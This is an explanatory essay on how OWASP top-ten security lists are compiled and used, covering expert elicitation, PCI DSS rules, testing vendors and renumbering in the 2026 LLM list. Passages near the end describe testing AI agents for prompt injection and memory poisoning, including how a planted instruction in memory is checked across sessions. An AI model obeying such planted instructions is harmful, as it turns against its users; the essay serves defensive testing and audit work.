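Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures self-awareness more than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. The study didn't compare the estimates with actual attacks, and experts in other fields are poorly calibrated, which is a reason not to assume that security experts do better.

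As a cheaper alternative, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The outcomes are not known, so nobody can tell which estimates were more accurate.

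### What these methods could fix in a top-ten vote

Vague questions are the easiest problem to fix. Participants in the SaferAI pilot asked how strong the victim's defenses were, how much time the attackers had and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or just once. The researchers had to discard answers from two experts who had misread the question. Voters asked to judge "importance" on a ballot have no way to discover that they interpret the question differently, but a round of discussion before the final vote would expose many of these differences.

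Discussion can't fix overlapping categories, however. In the MIT study, an AI that helps make a bioweapon fits both the dangerous capabilities category and the weapons and cyberattacks category, which are two of the top three risks. OWASP's voters face the same problem with the data poisoning and supply chain categories.

Private first estimates should reduce anchoring on other people's views. OWASP could also hide last year's order and shuffle the candidates for each voter. But organizers can introduce anchors too. In the pilot, six of the seven first estimates for the easiest exercise were within ten percentage points of the 25 percent the researchers had supplied. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

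A protocol can require organizers to define who counts as an expert and report who took part, which an open poll usually doesn't. Busy experts may still not take part. Only nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached for the ransomware study agreed to join, and 20 percent of the 826 people whom the MIT team could track completed its survey. Those who accept may be unusually worried about the subject.

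Threats with no track record are the hardest for experts to assess. Test questions can identify people who are good at estimating known attacks, but nobody can check whether that skill extends to attacks that have barely begun. For these threats, wide ranges and written reasons from experts are probably more useful than a precise rank.

### What it would cost

In an open poll on 20 threats, each voter gives 20 scores, which takes a few minutes. Estimating four factors for each threat would require 80 estimates, each with a range. The SaferAI pilot allowed 15 minutes per estimate, including discussion, and paid experts $200 for two hours. At that rate, each expert would need 20 hours and cost $2,000, and a panel of ten would cost $20,000, excluding analysts' pay. These figures may be too low, because the researchers thought the experts had needed more time. In the ransomware study, 50 estimates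 per expert over two rounds took weeks or months.

OWASP could use much less of its experts' time by keeping the poll and eliciting figures only for the five threats where the vote and the incident record disagreed most. The elicitation would take each expert about five hours.

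## How top-ten lists became requirements and checklists

Errors in a ranking matter more once companies have to follow it. OWASP published its first web list in 2003 to make developers aware of common flaws. By the end of 2004, the payment card companies had copied the ten entries of the second edition into their security rules, and merchants had to show that they prevented each one.

### The payment card rules

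The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual requirement, not a law, for businesses that handle card data. Card companies impose it on banks, and banks impose it on merchants, who can face fines or higher fees if they don't comply. Its treatment of the OWASP list has changed several times.

| Version | What it required of web developers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2004) | Follow guidelines such as OWASP's, and prevent ten flaws, which were the entries on OWASP's 2004 list |
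| 1.2 (2008) | Prevent the ten flaws on OWASP's 2007 list, or those on any newer edition |
| 2.0 (2010) | Prevent a list of common flaws and keep up with best practice, with OWASP and the CWE Top 25 among the examples |
| 4.0 (2022) | Prevent broad classes of attack, with no mention of OWASP in the requirement |

OWASP had left its 2004 entries unranked. The card companies numbered them 6.5.1 to 6.5.10, and ten warnings became ten obligations.

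The 2008 wording went furthest, because OWASP's volunteers could change a merchant's duties by publishing a new edition of the list. The edition they published in April 2010 added, among other entries, unvalidated redirects, where a site forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose. Merchants then had to prevent that flaw because OWASP had listed it. OWASP removed the entry in 2017.

Auditors mostly checked processes. Under version 1.2, they reviewed a company's written development process, confirmed that it included training in secure coding, interviewed some developers, and checked that the company had a way to catch each listed flaw. Under version 3, penetration tests of applications had to cover at least the listed flaws. A merchant who pays for a test mainly to pass an audit has little reason to buy more than the minimum, so the tests probably often covered only those flaws.

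The rules also created a market. From mid-2008, merchants had to either get their public web applications reviewed for flaws or put a web application firewall in front of them. Vendors of scanners and firewalls sold reports sorted by requirement number, which merchants could hand to their auditors.

Version 4 names classes such as injection, attacks on access control and attacks on business logic, in a list that is explicitly incomplete. It also includes any high-risk flaw that the company's own monitoring finds. This formally removes the cutoff at ten, but many companies probably still use the OWASP list to show what they covered. The change makes the auditor's job harder, because attacks on business logic are much more difficult to check for than cross-site scripting.

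### What OWASP intended

OWASP called its web list primarily an awareness document in the 2021 edition, but acknowledged that organizations had treated it as a de facto standard from the start. It said that anyone using the list for coding or testing should regard it as "the bare minimum and just a starting point". For a standard that an auditor can verify, OWASP recommended its Application Security Verification Standard, which has several hundred specific requirements.

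OWASP discouraged vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, calling such claims "simply untrue", partly because some entries can't be tested. For example, "Insecure Design", new in 2021, covers applications whose makers never planned for a particular kind of abuse, and scanners can't detect that omission.

Vendors make similar claims about the AI lists. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* claims "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks". The company may well have a relevant product for each risk, but buyers need to know how much of each risk remains, since a product that stopped 5 percent of the attacks in every category would also cover all ten.

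OWASP describes its LLM list as a "guide", but Scott Clinton, who chairs the generative AI project, spoke of "community-driven standards and resources" in OWASP's September announcement. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, points out that nothing OWASP publishes has legal force, but says that its documents appear in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and internal engineering standards, and that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. Respan gives no figures for this and benefits if customers believe it, but the history of PCI DSS makes the claim plausible.

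### Whether listed flaws became rarer

If the web list works, the flaws on it should have become less common. *Have Things Changed Now?* (Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda, 2012) looked for signs of this in about a decade of public vulnerability reports, focusing on flaws that arise when a program doesn't check its input, such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Attacks on these flaws had not become much more complex, and many of the flaws were still simple. If developers had learned to avoid the easy mistakes, the remaining flaws should have been harder to exploit. The paper concludes that developers either didn't know about these flaws or couldn't prevent them, despite efforts by OWASP, MITRE and SANS to raise awareness.

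The study used data on flaws that somebody had found and published. Developers who read the list and wrote safe code didn't appear in that data, so the study could have missed a fall in the share of applications with these flaws.

More recent figures do measure that share. Veracode, which sells code scanning, reported in 2025 that 52 percent of the applications it tested had no flaw from the OWASP Top 10, up from 32 percent five years earlier. Veracode's customers may have improved faster than everyone else, and OWASP regrouped the list in 2021, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same flaws. Still, the regrouping is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point improvement.

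It is harder to say how much of the improvement the list caused, because software frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build applications, improved over the same years. Many frameworks now defend against cross-site request forgery by putting a secret random value in every form and rejecting any request that lacks it, as a request forged by another site would. This protects the application even if the developer has never heard of the attack. When OWASP dropped this flaw from the list in 2017, it reported finding the flaw in only 5 percent of applications and gave the frameworks' defenses as the reason.

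Broken access control, by comparison, has been on the list in some form since 2003 and still ranked first in 2021 and 2025. A framework can't determine which customer should see which invoice, so developers have to write those rules themselves. The list publicized both flaws, but only request forgery had an automatic defense, which suggests that the defense did more than the publicity to reduce request forgery.

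Two flaws are a small sample, and the list may have prompted framework developers to add the defenses. In that case, its most valuable readers were the few people who maintain frameworks. A better test would compare applications whose framework added a defense with applications whose framework didn't. In an invented example, the share with cross-site scripting falls from 30 to 10 percent in the first group and from 30 to 25 percent in the second. The list's publicity reached both groups, so it could explain at most about 5 points of the first group's 20-point fall, and the new defense would account for the other 15.

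Developers of LLM applications can expect less help of this kind with prompt injection, because a model has no separate channel for instructions. Frameworks could help more with excessive agency, for example by giving new agents read-only access by default.

### How the list shapes the next round of data

A list can also influence the data used to compile the next one. Vendors build tests for the listed flaws because customers ask for them, the tests find those flaws, and the vendors send the results to OWASP.

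OWASP saw a direct form of this in 2017, when it asked contributors for data on roughly 30 CWEs and let them add others. It later explained that they rarely did. For 2021 it asked for everything they had found, and the number of CWEs in the data rose to almost 400.

An open question doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that a listed flaw and an unlisted flaw are each present in 20 percent of applications, and vendors check 900 applications for the listed flaw and 100 for the unlisted one. Perfect tests would find 180 and 20 cases. OWASP's incidence rate corrects for the different number of applications checked, so it would be 20 percent for both flaws. But vendors have had years to improve the test for the listed flaw. If it catches 80 percent of cases and the newer test catches 30 percent, the measured rates are 16 and 6 percent, and the listed flaw looks almost three times as common.

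Listing a flaw can also lower its measured rate and push it off the list, because customers who know that a test is coming may fix the listed flaws first. Whether this effect is stronger than the opposite one probably depends on how easy the flaw is to fix.

The incident data for the 2026 LLM list came from public databases rather than from testing companies, but the categories raise a similar problem. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge a "taxonomy-frame circularity", meaning that their results partly reflect which categories their classifier tended to assign. They could not have counted any incidents for a threat outside their 20 candidates, however much harm it did.

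Each OWASP list could shape the next one even more if OWASP starts to use results from AI security tests. Respan's reports already attach an OWASP identifier to each confirmed finding, so the findings would be easy to submit in a future data call, but they would already be sorted into the old list's categories.

### Tests sold by entry number

Testing companies use the LLM list to decide what to test. Hatagale describes SecureLayer7's process in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025), explained*, and calls the list "a coverage map, not a tick-box list". The testers first identify which of the ten entries apply to the customer's system. They then run a set of prepared attacks for each of those entries and write new ones by hand wherever an attack partly works. Their report has notes on all ten entries, so auditors can see what they covered.

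A short list is a sensible source of headings for reports. A customer can compare reports from two companies if both use the same headings, and can ask about any heading with nothing under it.

Respan explains that anyone who can talk to an agent can test for some entries in the OWASP Top 10, but that testing for supply chain problems and data poisoning requires access to the systems that build the model and feed it data. It advises testers to mark an entry they couldn't reach as untested instead of counting it as a pass. If a tester can reach six entries and finds nothing wrong, "no problems found in the OWASP Top 10" and "six entries passed, four not tested" both describe the result, but a buyer can learn what remains unknown only from the second.

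Respan's service also gives each agent a letter grade, and a company can set its software pipeline to block any release below a chosen grade. For developers at a company that does this, the list is effectively a rule, even though no regulator requires it.

A checklist can leave out much of the list it is based on. The testing company Citadelo says the 2026 document has 122 pages, up from 46. Citadelo's own checklist has nine items, which cover permissions, spending limits and human approval, among other matters. The company says it chose the changes that matter most, but the checklist has nothing specific on supply chain, data poisoning or misinformation, which are three of the list's ten entries.

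### What renumbering costs

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so a new order gives most of them new numbers. Only LLM01 has meant the same thing in all three editions, and seven of the ten numbers have had three different meanings. These are four of them, from Respan's comparison of the editions:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
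| LLM05 | Supply chain | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

Suppose that in 2025 a company wrote a control labeled "LLM06" that requires a person to approve every deletion by an agent. In 2026 an auditor looks up LLM06, finds that it now refers to unbounded consumption, and asks for evidence of spending limits, which the approval records don't contain. A careful auditor will notice the mismatch and lose an hour, but a careless one may mark LLM06 as covered because a control has that label, even though nothing stops an attacker from running up a huge bill.

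Published advice has the same problem. Hatagale, using the 2025 numbers, writes that a read-only assistant with no tools "rarely needs LLM06 testing". That is reasonable for the 2025 list, where LLM06 is excessive agency, because such an assistant can't take many actions. A reader who applied the advice to the 2026 list would skip tests for unbounded consumption, even though anyone can send a chatbot thousands of long requests. Hatagale also recommends testing for LLM01, LLM05 and LLM08 in a system that searches documents uploaded by users. In 2025, LLM05 meant improper output handling and LLM08 meant vector weaknesses. A buyer who looked up those two numbers in the 2026 list would order tests for data poisoning and hidden context exposure, and could miss the weaknesses most specific to document search.

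OWASP adds the year to each number, as in "LLM06:2026", which identifies the edition as long as people copy the whole label. They also need to know which edition is current. Eric (2026), who wrote the Chinese-language guide *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, checked OWASP's site on August 5 and August 12. The new edition was available on a resources page, but both times the list's main page still showed the 2025 edition and a statement that there was nothing newer.

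Numbers that don't depend on rank would avoid most of this. CWE-1427 will mean prompt injection whether MITRE ranks it 1st or 400th. A company could tie its controls to CWE numbers where they exist and use the OWASP list only to set priorities. This wouldn't work for entries such as misinformation, which has no obvious equivalent among software weaknesses.

### Nine frameworks and no mandate

The 2026 edition includes an appendix that maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks. Invicti lists all nine: three from MITRE, including the CWE catalogue; two from NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI; the Cloud Security Alliance's set of AI controls; and three from OWASP itself. The appendix replaces the links that used to follow each entry and specifies which version of each framework it refers to.

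A mapping to NIST's framework saves work for a company that already reports against it, because the company can reuse evidence it has collected. Tying the mapping to specific framework versions keeps its meaning from changing unnoticed, but someone has to redo it when a framework is revised.

A mapping shows that two documents deal with related subjects, but not that meeting one satisfies the other. For example, the appendix might link a framework's access management control to excessive agency. A company that requires every employee to log in might record that control as met even though its agent can still delete any customer's files.

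The links also don't make the list official, since OWASP can map its entries to a NIST document without NIST requiring anyone to use them. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* states that neither AI list is a compliance framework, though it considers both easy to map to NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. The web list had PCI DSS, but no binding rule appears to play the same role for the LLM list.

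Other OWASP work is closer to official standards. According to its website, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide, shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and a draft security standard for the AI Act. OWASP's top ten for agents had reviewers from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, according to OWASP's announcement. Their involvement lends the list credibility, but a review by an employee doesn't commit an agency to enforcing it.

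A top-ten list could still become binding through the standards that support a law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026, applies in full from December 11, 2027, as Constantin notes. Manufacturers will be able to show that they comply by following technical standards. If such a standard ever cites an OWASP list, the effect will depend on the wording. Naming the list as an example would leave companies free to go further or choose something else. Copying the entries would lock in one edition. Requiring the latest edition, as PCI DSS did in 2008, would make a volunteer vote binding, and for the current LLM list that vote was a survey of about 29 people.

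### The threats below the cutoff

Companies test for the threats on a top-ten list, train staff on them and check for them in audits. The threat in 11th place gets none of this automatically, though it may do almost as much harm. If the tenth threat is expected to cost $1 million a year and the 11th $980,000, a company that tests only for the top ten will not test for the 11th.

In 2026 the list left out persistent memory poisoning and the exploitation of tool interfaces, which voters had ranked fourth and seventh. Lambros and Wilson write that the working group is "tracking" the new candidates but don't explain why it left them out.

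Accounts of the official document suggest two reasons why OWASP added new attacks to existing entries instead of creating new categories. According to Respan, OWASP thought that thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it. The other possible reason is the boundary between the LLM list and a separate list for agents, which are models that act on their own with tools and memory.

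The boundary between the two lists explains the omission better. Memory poisoning and tool misuse were both already on the agents' list, published eight months earlier, and a category that voters ranked fourth had strong support, although few incidents had been recorded. But OWASP didn't apply the boundary consistently. Excessive agency is also mainly about what a model can do with its tools, yet it stayed on the LLM list and rose to third. It had the advantage of already being on the list. Because the length was fixed at ten, any new entry would have pushed out one for which companies already had controls and tests.

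Companies that use both lists are little affected by this. Those that test only against the LLM list depend on how closely the tester reads it. The prompt injection entry covers persistent memory, but a checklist can leave that detail out. In its checklist, Citadelo tells companies to map every place where untrusted content can reach the model. Its examples include user input, uploaded files, web pages, retrieved documents and emails, but not memory or the tool descriptions that a model reads.

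The omission matters because an ordinary prompt injection test can miss memory poisoning. In an ordinary test, the tester plants an instruction in a document, asks the agent to read it and checks whether the agent obeys. A poisoned memory may have no effect at that point. To find it, the tester has to start a new session, ask for something unrelated and see whether the planted instruction affects the answer.

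A longer list would reduce the problem, but it would get less attention. OWASP already has a standard with hundreds of requirements for web applications, and far more people know the Top 10. Security teams, auditors and buyers need a common vocabulary, and ten names are easier to learn than 300. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly readers lose interest as a list grows, so there is no evidence that ten is better than eight or 15.

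Companies can use a top-ten list and still catch threats it omits by first examining their own systems. The security company Mend.io advises them to ask whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. A component that keeps information between sessions needs a memory test, regardless of which list includes memory poisoning. PCI DSS version 4 already takes this approach to payment software by covering both the flaws it names and the high-risk flaws a company finds itself. A contract for testing an AI agent could likewise list the ten entries and add any threats found by asking those three questions.
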